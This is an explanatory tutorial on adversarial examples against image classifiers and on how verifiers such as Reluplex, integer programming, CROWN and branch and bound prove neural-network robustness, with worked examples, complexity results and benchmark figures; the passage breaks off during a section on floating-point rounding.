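# Verifying and testing image classifiers against adversarial inputs

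## What it means to test or to verify a model against an attacker

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign or handwritten digits. Most classifiers in current use are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts using example pictures. These networks can match people on ordinary photographs and still fail when somebody deliberately makes a small change to one. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture that a network labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the network labels it a race car with equal confidence. Engineers can test a classifier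 for such failures by attacking it and counting how many attacks succeed, or verify it by trying to prove that no permitted alteration changes its answer.

### The classifier and the attacker

A network receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The network computes a score function F, which gives one score per class, and the classifier f returns the class with the highest score, f(x) = argmax F_i(x). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, distinguishes F from f. The distinction matters because the scores change continuously as the image changes, but the predicted class changes abruptly wherever the two highest scores tie. These ties form the decision boundary, and an attacker wants to push an image across it.

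An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers to define it by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, but concedes that the field has no agreed definition. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as any altered image that is within a set distance of the original and that the classifier gets wrong. A proof needs the distance-based definition, because no program can check what somebody intended.

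A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), organizes its taxonomy of attacks in much the same way. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) illustrates these categories with road signs. In a "white-box" setting, the attacker has the network's structure and parameters and can run a private copy. In a "black-box" setting, the attacker has to guess, or submit images and observe the model's answers. Some attackers can give the model an image file directly, while others must alter the physical sign and let a camera photograph it. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "yield" for a stop sign. The threat model must also limit the alteration, because painting a yield symbol over a stop sign changes the right answer, and a classifier that then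 returns "yield" is correct.

Researchers usually set that limit as a distance. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. All inputs within a distance ε of x make up the perturbation ball around x. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 2/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.0078 and an L2 distance of about 0.43. Changing only one value by 0.43 gives the same L2 distance, but an L∞ distance 55 times as large. The choice of distance therefore matters, because an L∞ ball that allows a slight change to every value excludes a large change to one value, while an L2 ball can allow both.

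With a ball in hand, robustness has an exact meaning. A classifier f is ε-robust at an image x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition does not depend on the right answer, so a proof of this property, or certificate, shows that a prediction is stable and not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. If a network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate there shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for all images within ε. The definition also applies to one image at a time, because no classifier with more than one answer could meet it everywhere. Such a classifier has a boundary between answers, and for any ε above zero, images close enough to the boundary fail the condition. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) define a global variant, which requires that the scores of any two nearby inputs differ by no more than a tolerance, but they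 could prove it only for small networks.

### Testing, verification and validation

In their 2017 post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving strong reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Software engineers add a third activity, validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* distinguishes the last two with questions from the computer scientist Barry Boehm, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. For a classifier, validation means checking whether ε-robustness in the chosen ball is the property people need.

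Correct behavior is harder to specify for an image classifier than for a sorting program, whose specification fits on one line. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense, because ideally its labels would match those a person would give, and nobody can write human perception as a formula. Requiring the same label throughout the ball of radius ε around an image is a substitute for a full specification. It assumes that people would give every image in the ball the same label, which is safe for a tiny ε but becomes less safe as ε grows.

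Even once the property is settled, an attacker needs to find only one failing input, while a verifier must show that none exists. The verifier can't check every input individually. If each of 3,072 pixel values may move by up to two steps either way, the ball around a single small image holds 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 2,148 digits. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, attribute much of the difficulty of defence to the need for good outputs on every possible input. They contrast this with cryptography, where under reasonable assumptions the defender can reliably send a message that the attacker cannot read.

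Testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that make a system fail, but a defender needs an upper bound. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the same weakness in ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The problem is worse with an adversary, who can deliberately send the inputs that the tester left out. A network that withstands one attack may fail against another that uses more computation. A proof covers every input inside its ball. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) points out that a network that passes verification is therefore robust to any attack in that set, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Such a proof depends only on the part of the threat model that defines what the attacker may change, because even an attacker with full knowledge of the network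 cannot find an adversarial input where none exists.

### Three accuracies and one hundred images

Researchers report attack results as empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the attacks tried. They report proof results as certified accuracy, the share that it gets right and for which a proof shows that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around the image. True robust accuracy, the share that is both correct and stable throughout that ball, lies between the two and is usually unknown.

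A hypothetical set of 100 images shows how testing and verification relate. The classifier labels 90 of them correctly when they are not attacked. Attacks succeed against 25 of those 90 and fail against the other 65. A verifier proves that 48 of the 65 have no adversarial example in the ball, and it gives no verdict on the remaining 17. Suppose that, unknown to the evaluator, 6 of the 17 have an adversarial example that the attacks missed and the other 11 have none.

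| Group of images | Number | Certified | Truly robust | Empirically robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | no | no | no |
| Attack succeeded | 25 | no | no | no |
| No attack found, no proof, adversarial example exists | 6 | no | no | yes |
| No attack found, no proof, none exists | 11 | no | yes | yes |
| Proof found | 48 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Share of all 100** | | **48%** | **59%** | **65%** |

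Chiron and colleagues give the general ordering, certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy, and the reasons for it. An attack can miss the worst case, so the empirical figure can only be too high. A certified radius never exceeds the true one, so the certified figure can only be too low. Testing has shown that at least 35 of the 100 images are vulnerable or misclassified even without an attack, and proof has shown that at most 52 are. A stronger attack could lower the empirical figure from 65 towards 59, and a sharper verifier could raise the certified figure from 48 towards 59, but the true figure of 59 changes only if the network does.

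The two figures can be compared only if they refer to the same images and the same ball, and a result of 48% at one ε is weak evidence about the result at another. Some certificates are also probabilistic and hold with a stated high confidence rather than with certainty. The proofs cover 48 particular images. The claim that about 48% of future images would also pass is a statistical estimate, which assumes that future images resemble the test set. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about error on new inputs drawn from the same source, but Goodfellow and Papernot note that these are often so conservative that engineers do not use them.

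Two terms from logic, "sound" and "complete", help explain how the 11 images can be robust without a proof. A verifier is sound if it never declares something safe when it is unsafe. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "safe" misses no true property but is dangerous. Kohli and colleagues describe their method as sound but incomplete. It computes a bound on how badly the network can violate a property, and sometimes the bound is too loose to prove a property that holds.

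A verifier that is both sound and complete can need a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, is NP-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. A complete verifier with a time limit will therefore sometimes stop without an answer, just as an incomplete verifier does. The ordering of the three accuracies depends on soundness. If an unsound verifier certified even a few of the vulnerable images, the 48% could no longer be trusted as a lower bound.

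### The argument of 2017

Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," and supported the second half with a short survey of the verifiers that existed at the time.

The oldest of these verification systems comes from Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied a network with three hidden neurons that predicts one coordinate of the tip of a robot arm from its joint angles, and they wanted to prove that the prediction stays within limits for every permitted input. The 2017 post describes this slightly inaccurately, as showing that a network's output class stays constant across a neighbourhood. The training examples all lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. On held-out examples the network's typical error was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella say would be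 very satisfactory for most applications. Yet their tool found joint angles for which the prediction went beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres. This small example shows that a network's worst-case behaviour can be very different from its average performance. The journal version of the post's argument, by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, omits this work and calls the system of Huang and colleagues the first.

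Huang and colleagues applied their tool to image classifiers, including networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The tool replaces the infinitely many points of a region with a finite grid, searches the grid exhaustively and carries the analysis through the network layer by layer. If the grid is fine enough that no change of class between its points can go undetected, the search finds any adversarial example in the region. They admit that checking this condition is generally intractable for a deep network. The tool also examines only selected dimensions to keep the search manageable. Goodfellow and Papernot object that it could therefore miss an attack through a unit it had set aside as irrelevant. Katz and colleagues object to the grid itself. Huang and colleagues can answer that digital images are already grids, with 256 levels per value. This seems right for the input layer but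 is less convincing for the inner layers, where the values are real numbers.

Reluplex, the tool of Katz and colleagues, dropped such assumptions but could handle only small networks. They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five numbers as input, whereas even a small image has thousands. They checked local robustness at five points of one network, and the slowest proof took about four hours.

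Better engineering might make these tools faster, but Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits that it would not remove. First, the tools examine only the neighbourhood of a given point x, and nobody can list every x that matters because nobody can foresee every image that a camera will record. Second, the choice of neighbourhood is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers pick small balls because people agree that everything inside them deserves one label, but the full region that deserves that label is presumably larger and irregular in shape. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe an attack that exploits this second limit. After a defender proves that an L∞ ball contains no adversarial examples, the attacker finds a new way to alter the image that keeps its meaning but moves it far outside the ball.

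In 2017 models broke so easily that tests on unusual inputs were enough to expose their flaws. Goodfellow and Papernot expected that as defences improved, testing might no longer be enough, and researchers would need verification to judge the defences at all. They thought that a guarantee about which inputs a model handles correctly would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification". But they acknowledged that perhaps no model can be both fully robust and accurate, in which case a verifier would have nothing to confirm. They added that if full proofs stay out of reach, methods closer to testing might give partial assurance, as fuzzing (running a program on masses of generated inputs) has done in computer security.

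The post's own reasoning implies that high accuracy against one attack does not show that a defence is strong, since an attacker may use a different one. Yet the passage promoting CleverHans, the authors' library of standard attacks, says that high accuracy against one of the library's attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". The 2018 version says only that the defence overcomes that standard implementation, and adds that such tests do not replace verification.

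The parts of the 2017 claim have to be judged separately. Testing can give only a lower bound on a model's failures, as a matter of logic. The statement that engineers knew only how to test was a judgement on the tools of the day, and it is at least partly out of date, because verifiers for neural networks have met in a yearly competition since 2020. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification "an open problem", and the organisers generally do not know the correct answers to the competition's questions beforehand. The prediction comes true only if defences have improved so much that attacks no longer expose their flaws, which has to be checked against the record of attacks since 2017.

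## How a program proves that a network's answer cannot change

To prove that a network's label c for an image x is stable, a verifier compares the score of c with the score of each rival class i. The margin between them at a nearby image x′ is F_c(x′) − F_i(x′), and the label stays the same as long as every margin is above zero throughout the perturbation ball. Subtraction is linear, so a program can append it to the network as one more layer. The verifier must then show that the extended network's smallest output on the ball is greater than zero. An L∞ ball is convenient because it is a box, in which each pixel value varies within its own interval independently of the others.

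Without ReLUs the whole network would be one linear function, and its minimum over a box would follow directly from the signs of its coefficients. ReLUs make the problem hard, and two of them are enough to show how:

f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1.

The task is to prove that f is always positive. For x ≤ 0 both ReLUs output zero, so f(x) = 0.25. For x > 0 both pass their input on, so f(x) = 0.25 − x + 2x = 0.25 + x. The minimum is therefore 0.25, which is positive. A person can check these two cases by hand, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for thousands of ReLUs, where there are too many cases to list.

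### Exact search: Reluplex and integer programming

An exact verifier searches for an input that violates the property. It gives every quantity in the network a variable: h₁ = x and h₂ = 2x for the inputs to the ReLUs, a₁ and a₂ for their outputs, and y = 0.25 − a₁ + a₂ for the result. It then adds the input range, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the opposite of the property, y ≤ 0. If some values satisfy all these conditions as well as a₁ = ReLU(h₁) and a₂ = ReLU(h₂), then x is a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds. All the conditions except the two ReLU ones are linear equations or inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, handles well.

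Reluplex, a 2017 tool by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method by temporarily allowing ReLU conditions to fail and repairing them one at a time. In the example, a search could start from x = 0, a₁ = 0.25 and a₂ = 0. This gives y = 0 and satisfies every linear condition, but a₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0. Raising x to 0.25 repairs that, but h₂ then becomes 0.5, so a₂ must also rise to 0.5. This raises y to 0.5, which breaks y ≤ 0. Such repairs can continue for a long time, so Reluplex counts them for each ReLU. When a ReLU's count reaches five, Reluplex splits the search into a case where that ReLU is active (its input is at least zero) and one where it is inactive.

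Splitting on the first ReLU settles the example. If x ≥ 0, then 2x ≥ 0, so y = 0.25 + x, which is positive. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero and y = 0.25. One split decided both ReLUs because a bound on one variable implied a bound on another. Katz and colleagues often saw the same effect in their aircraft networks, where splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the rest. Without this effect the method would be impractical, since 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. For one property, which limits a score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, Reluplex finished 41 of 45 networks after about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing, and timed out on the other four. It solved eight easier queries in at most 93 seconds each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three of those eight within four hours each, and none of the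 four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express each ReLU with an on-off switch instead. Suppose a ReLU's input h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a switch s that must be 0 or 1, the conditions

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ h − l(1 − s)

are equivalent to a = ReLU(h). When s = 0, the first and third conditions force a to be zero. When s = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal h. An integer-programming solver can then search over the switches. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is "stable", meaning that it stays in one state for every input in the ball, and it needs no switch. Otherwise it is "unstable".

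The number of unstable ReLUs affected solving time much more than the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The first, trained with a method that makes proofs easier, averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained on images altered by an attack, averaged 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds. Solving time also depended on how precise l and u were. When the researchers replaced them with a cruder symmetric range, the mean time for the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

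For that easier network, they determined the robust accuracy exactly. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, 4.38% of the test images were either misclassified or could be altered to cause a misclassification. A strong attack had found only 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method could guarantee only that the figure was at most 5.82%. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs. At a distance of 8/255, they placed its error between 77.29% and 77.60%. This showed that exact search could handle a network of that size, but the network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered photographs, so the result did not show that a useful classifier that large could be proved robust.

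These encodings treat the network as a function on real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) stresses that a computer evaluates a slightly different function.

### Bounds from intervals

Encodings with switches need bounds l and u on the input to each ReLU, and interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation. Interval bound propagation passes a box through the network one layer at a time. If a layer computes Wx + b and its input box has centre c and half-widths r, the output box has centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU then turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). If the final interval for the margin lies above zero, the proof is complete without a search.

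In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2. The lowest value of f that these ranges allow is 0.25 − 1 + 0 = −0.75, so the proof fails. The bound is sound, but it combines two values that cannot occur together, because ReLU(x) equals 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(2x) equals 0 only for x ≤ 0. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not how the neurons are related. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the first layer's bounds are still exact, because the input pixels vary independently. Later layers combine neurons that depend on the same pixels, so their bounds are looser.

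How much the interval bounds loosen depends on how the network computes its function. Since ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) for every x, f(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is the same function as 0.25 + ReLU(x). Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of exactly 0.25 for the shorter network. Two networks can therefore agree on every input while only one of them has an interval proof, which is why some training methods adjust a network's weights to make it easier to verify.

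### Bounds from straight lines

A sharper method bounds each neuron with linear functions of the network's input, so that neurons that depend on the same pixel remain linked. The graph of an unstable ReLU is flat up to zero and rises afterwards. The smallest convex region that contains it, for h between l and u, is a triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

Letting the switch s in the integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. Replacing every unstable ReLU by its triangle turns the search for the minimum into a linear program, which standard solvers can handle without splitting into cases. The linear program's minimum can't exceed the true one, because the triangles contain every value the network can produce.

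In the example, ReLU(x) has a minus sign in f, so the worst case takes it as large as its triangle allows, which is (x + 1)/2. ReLU(2x) has a plus sign, so the worst case takes it as small as possible, which is the larger of 0 and 2x. Together these give

f(x) ≥ 0.25 − (x + 1)/2 + max(0, 2x).

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.25. This is better than −0.75 but still does not prove the property. At x = 0 the triangle allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5, although its real value there is 0.

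Linear programs are slow for large networks and make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with one line through the origin, a ≥ αh, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Each ReLU then has one line above it and one below. CROWN works backwards from the output. At each ReLU, it substitutes the lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. When it reaches the input, it has a linear function that lies below f everywhere in the ball, and a short formula gives the minimum of that function over a box.

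For the example, this linear function is −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x, and its minimum over the interval is −0.25 − |2α − 0.5|.

| Slope α | Linear lower bound on f(x) | Its minimum for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 − 0.5x | −0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 + 0.5x | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.25 + 1.5x | −1.75 |

Every slope in the table gives a valid bound, but α = 1 gives a looser one than plain intervals. The slope 0.5 makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, as in the older methods Fast-Lin and DeepZ. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each unstable ReLU its own adjustable slope and improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any time.

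With the best slopes, this method gives the same bound as the linear program if both start from the same l and u, as the value −0.25 illustrates. Xu and colleagues note that it can also give a tighter bound. The values l and u for deeper layers come from the same kind of calculation, so adjusting the slopes can tighten them too, while the usual linear program keeps them fixed. This cannot improve the bound in the example, because the ranges of x and 2x are already exact.

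### Splitting into cases

If the lower bound on f is zero or less, the verifier can divide the region and bound each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. It keeps a list of unproved parts, splits one of them, computes a lower bound for each new part, and discards those whose bound is above zero. The verifier has proved the property when the list is empty, and has disproved it if it finds an input where f is zero or less.

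Splitting the example at x = 0 leaves no unstable ReLU in either part. On the left f(x) = 0.25, and on the right the linear bound is the function itself, 0.25 + x, so both parts have a minimum of 0.25 and two branches complete the proof. Intervals need more branches because their lower bound on the part from 0 to 1 is still 0.25 − 1 + 0 = −0.75. A program that kept halving the unproved parts would need five pieces, with boundaries at 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Tighter bounds need fewer pieces but usually take longer to compute for each one, and much of verifier design is balancing the two.

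A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or the state of a ReLU. Splitting inputs works for aircraft networks with five inputs. For an image with thousands of pixel values, halving the range of one value changes very little, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split ReLU states. Under a common rule, BaBSR, the verifier estimates how much splitting each ReLU would raise the bound and splits the one with the highest estimate.

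Xu and colleagues found that branch and bound with simple bound propagation is incomplete even after it has tried every combination of splits, although some earlier work had assumed otherwise. Suppose that a program splits on both ReLUs of the example. One of the four resulting branches requires x ≥ 0 and 2x < 0, which no number satisfies. Simple bound propagation replaces ReLU(x) by x and ReLU(2x) by 0 but still considers the whole interval from −1 to 1, so it computes a minimum of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for this empty branch. No unstable ReLU is left to split, so the program stops without an answer. Xu and colleagues solved this by using a linear program to check whether a branch is empty, but only where this was unavoidable, and ran everything else in large batches on a GPU. Their verifier was about 30 times as fast as a basic version built on linear programs and up to three times as fast as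 the best complete verifiers of the time.

Current leading tools follow this design. The descriptions here are the teams' own, as reproduced in the report on the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound on GPUs. It includes the conditions from each split in the bound calculation, so the bound for x ≥ 0 doesn't have to cover negative x. It also adds "cutting planes", extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values, and can use integer programming for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of splits leads to a contradiction, it identifies the splits responsible and avoids combining them again. PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks.

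Each additional ReLU the program must split can double the number of branches. Ten such ReLUs give up to 1,024 branches, 20 give up to about a million, and 121, the average number of unstable ReLUs in the easier digit network, would give up to about 2.7 × 10³⁶. This doubling does occur for the sum of k copies of f, each with its own input. The best triangle bound on the sum is −0.25k. Splitting one input at zero raises the bound on its copy from −0.25 to 0.25 in both branches, so on every path through the search, the program must split more than half of the inputs before the bound on the sum becomes positive. The proof takes 2,048 branches with 20 copies and about 2.1 million with 40.

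A person would prove the 40 copies positive one at a time, using two branches for each and 80 in total. The statement is easy to prove, but the number of branches explodes because of how this method handles the sum. Real networks can also need far fewer branches than the worst case. For the digit network with 121 unstable ReLUs, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues explored a mean of 1.9 branches per image and a median of zero.

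### Why no method can be fast on every network

A cleverer algorithm would avoid the doubling in many cases, but almost certainly not in all, because Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network can imitate any 3-SAT formula. Such a formula joins clauses of three terms, such as (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C). Computer scientists regard it as hard to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true.

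The translation represents true by 1 and false by 0. "Not p" becomes 1 − p. The clause "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the values of its n clauses, so its output equals n only when the whole formula is true. In the two-clause example, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 give 1 + 0 = 1, so the second clause fails. Changing B to 1 gives 2, so the formula is true. A program that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

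The original proof contains errors. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part that excludes values such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, so it excludes nothing. They replace it with

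ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0,

which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repair the other half of the argument, which has to show that a claimed violation is quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself as evidence but did not show that its numbers could be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU as evidence. Once those states are given, only a linear program remains. The theorem is therefore correct, although its first proof was not.

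Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Their construction allows all input values from 0 to 1, which is an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly mid-grey image. Restricting inputs to the kind of box used for image classifiers therefore does not make the problem easier. However, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

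The NP-complete problem is to decide whether a violating input exists. An attacker who finds one can prove it by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for every network, that none exists. If P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, every sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is slow on some of them. Faster hardware helps little when the number of branches doubles with each split, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more splits in the same time.

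The theorem does not show that the networks people train are hard to verify. The networks it relies on encode logic puzzles. Even among trained networks with the same architecture, verification time can vary widely, and it differed by a factor of nearly 40 between the two digit classifiers. The theorem also does not limit the size of network that a program can verify, and it does not rule out verifiers that are always fast and sound but incomplete.

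### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Because exact search can be so slow, researchers hoped that better relaxations would prove most properties without splitting. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* and showed that CROWN, DeepZ and several methods that had looked unrelated all approximate the same kind of problem, in which each ReLU gets its own convex region. The tightest such region is the triangle, so no method in this family can give a better bound than the triangles do. In the worked example, that limit is −0.25.

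Salman and colleagues computed the limit for a range of networks that classify digits and small photographs, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The limit was only slightly better than the result of an existing fast method by Wong and Kolter, so better approximations could have helped only a little. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that each method could prove with the smallest change at which projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that alters an image step by step, changed the label. The attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven radius.

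Such a gap could come from loose bounds or a weak attack. The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues suggest that loose bounds were the main cause. For one digit classifier trained against attacks, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images, while an earlier relaxation could guarantee only that the figure was at most 15.41%. The exact figure was 9.74%, so the relaxation accounted for 5.67 of the 6.38 percentage points between the attack's result and the guarantee. This is one network, but it was not trained to make the bounds tight, and tight bounds are least likely for such networks.

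The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron separately, and adding one condition that links the two neurons avoids it in the example. ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x) for every x, so the condition a₂ ≥ 2a₁ can be added to the triangles. This gives f(x) ≥ 0.25 + a₁ ≥ 0.25, which proves the property without a split. No set of triangles can express this condition, because each triangle involves only one ReLU. Some cutting planes supply conditions of this type. Salman and colleagues also place branch and bound outside their framework, along with relaxations based on semidefinite programming, which can represent products of neuron values.

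*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) improves on the triangle without linking different ReLUs. The triangle is the tightest region when only the range of a ReLU's input h is known. But h is normally a weighted sum of several values, and knowing the range of each allows further valid inequalities. A fast algorithm that used them surpassed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier on a set of test networks. These inequalities would not help with the worked example, because each ReLU there has a single input. The barrier therefore limits only a popular family of methods, so it is weaker than the NP-completeness result, which applies to every complete verifier.

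### Clipping and proof sharing

Recent work has mostly tried to make better use of bounds that a verifier has already computed. A linear bound that fails to prove the property on a whole region often proves it on part of that region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) removes the proved part before the program continues. In the worked example, the slope α = 1 gave the worst minimum in the table, −1.75. But its line, −0.25 + 1.5x, is positive for every x above 1/6, so only the interval from −1 to 1/6 remains to be proved. On that interval the upper edge of the triangle for ReLU(x) is lower, at (x + 1)/7, and the triangle bound on f rises to 0.25 − 1/7, or about 0.11, which proves the property without a split.

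The condition from a ReLU split can shrink the region in the same way. The condition x ≥ 0 reduces the interval to [0, 1], which also fixes the state of ReLU(2x). For networks with many inputs, Zhou and colleagues offer two versions. "Relaxed clipping" computes a smaller box with a direct formula and updates all the neurons' bounds from it. "Complete clipping" uses the conditions to tighten the bounds of selected neurons individually, which is more precise but takes more computation. In their comparison, complete clipping was over 880 times as fast as calling Gurobi for a similarly accurate answer.

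The largest gain was on a benchmark of control systems, where complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million (96%). The running time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, and the number of proved properties stayed at 40. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. For image classifiers, the gain was a few more proved properties per benchmark. The table shows how many properties each method proved, for the ordinary branch-and-bound method β-CROWN and for BICCOS, a version with cutting planes.

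| Image benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Most that any method could prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Even the best combination left 37 of the 168 cifar100 properties undecided. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, clipping raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61%.

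Proof sharing saves work across many similar proofs. It suits attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount, because the verifier then has to consider many choices of pixels for the same image. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method based on templates. A template is a box of neuron values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the label cannot change. If the box for a new choice of pixels lies inside the template at that layer, the old proof covers it and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

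The time a template can save depends on how early in the network it comes and how many cases it covers. For a network with seven layers that each take equally long to verify, and a template that covers 80% of cases, the model of Das and colleagues predicts that verification could be at most 2.3 times as fast with the template after the second layer, and at most 1.3 times as fast with it after the fifth. Building and checking templates also takes time, which reduces both speedups and can make the method slower than verifying without templates.

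Unstable ReLUs limit this method as well. A ReLU that is unstable in one case is also unstable in any template that contains that case, so a template that covers many different cases has the unstable ReLUs of all of them. Each one loosens the bounds in the later layers, until the verifier can no longer prove the template. Das and colleagues measured the share of neurons that stay stable across a set of cases, and found that templates are unlikely to save time when this share is low. Their tool, FastCert, tries a small sample of cases first and then chooses the layers for the templates, or uses no templates if they seem unlikely to help. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates, and saved seven hours over the full set of experiments.

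## Why a proof about a network may fail for the program that runs it

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the program computes a slightly different function. The difference is usually tiny, but if it changes the answer for even one image in the ball, the proven guarantee is false for that program.

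### Rounding and the order of addition

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision. The format can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2^53 + 1 therefore rounds to 2^53, so computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. In the 32-bit format, the default in the main machine-learning libraries, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

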